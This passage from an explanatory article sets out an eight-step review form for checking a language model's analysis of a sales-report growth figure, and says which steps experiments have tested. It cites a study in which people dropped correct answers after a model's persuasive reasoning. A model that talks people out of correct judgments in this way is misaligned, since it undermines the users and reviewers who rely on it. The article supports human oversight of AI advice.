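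A third rule would require a written reason for every withdrawn objection. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people explained why they had revised their answers after reading a model's analysis, and some wrote that they had deferred to it as a reliable or expert source. A supervisor could send such a reason back because it doesn't address the disputed point. It is less clear whether having to write a reason would have stopped anyone from deferring. The COVID-19 judges also had to explain their final decisions, and many still gave up correct answers, but the experiment had no comparison group that didn't have to explain.

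### An example of a review form

The form below combines these steps for the sales report. A step counts as untested if none of the experiments compared reviews with and without it. For a long report, the reviewer would fill in the form only for the few figures or claims that matter most.

| Step | Entry for the sales report | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the draft, work out the answer from the source documents. | "Revenue rose from 80 to 100 million euros, so growth is 25 percent." | Tested with AI, mostly with one-off advice |
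| 2. Write down the evidence. | "Accounts for both years. The change is divided by the starting figure." | Tested with AI, but only together with step 1 |
| 3. Write down what would change the judgment. | "A corrected revenue figure, or a company rule that defines growth differently." | Untested |
| 4. Ask the model for its reasoning without revealing the answer from step 1. | "How did you calculate the growth rate?" | Tested with AI, but only for the effect on the model's answers |
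| 5. State the objection and allow one reply of at most 100 words. | "The rate should be 25 percent." | Short replies tested only in another setting, political persuasion; a limit of one reply untested |
| 6. Open any source the model cites and compare it with step 3. | "The quarterly table is accurate but does not concern the formula." | Untested |
| 7. Keep or withdraw the objection, and name the evidence that decided it. | "Kept. The reply contains no new revenue figure and no company rule." | Untested |
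| 8. Have a colleague judge every withdrawn objection and some of the kept ones before reading the model's reply. | "25 percent is correct." | Tested only in another setting, auditing |

In the auditing experiment that supports step 8, a strict second review made auditors less likely to give in to contentious clients. Berger and colleagues' calculations support a similar step for AI advice, but their tie-breakers judged the case without knowing anyone else's answer.

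Step 3 is the main safeguard against stubbornness, because the reviewer commits to a condition for changing the answer as well as to the answer. A reviewer who wrongly insisted on 20 percent might have noted under step 3 that a company rule on the formula would settle the matter. If the model then cited the page of the finance manual with the rule to divide by the earlier year's revenue, the reviewer could look up the rule and withdraw the objection. The colleague in step 8 would see the page number beside the withdrawal and could check it in a minute.
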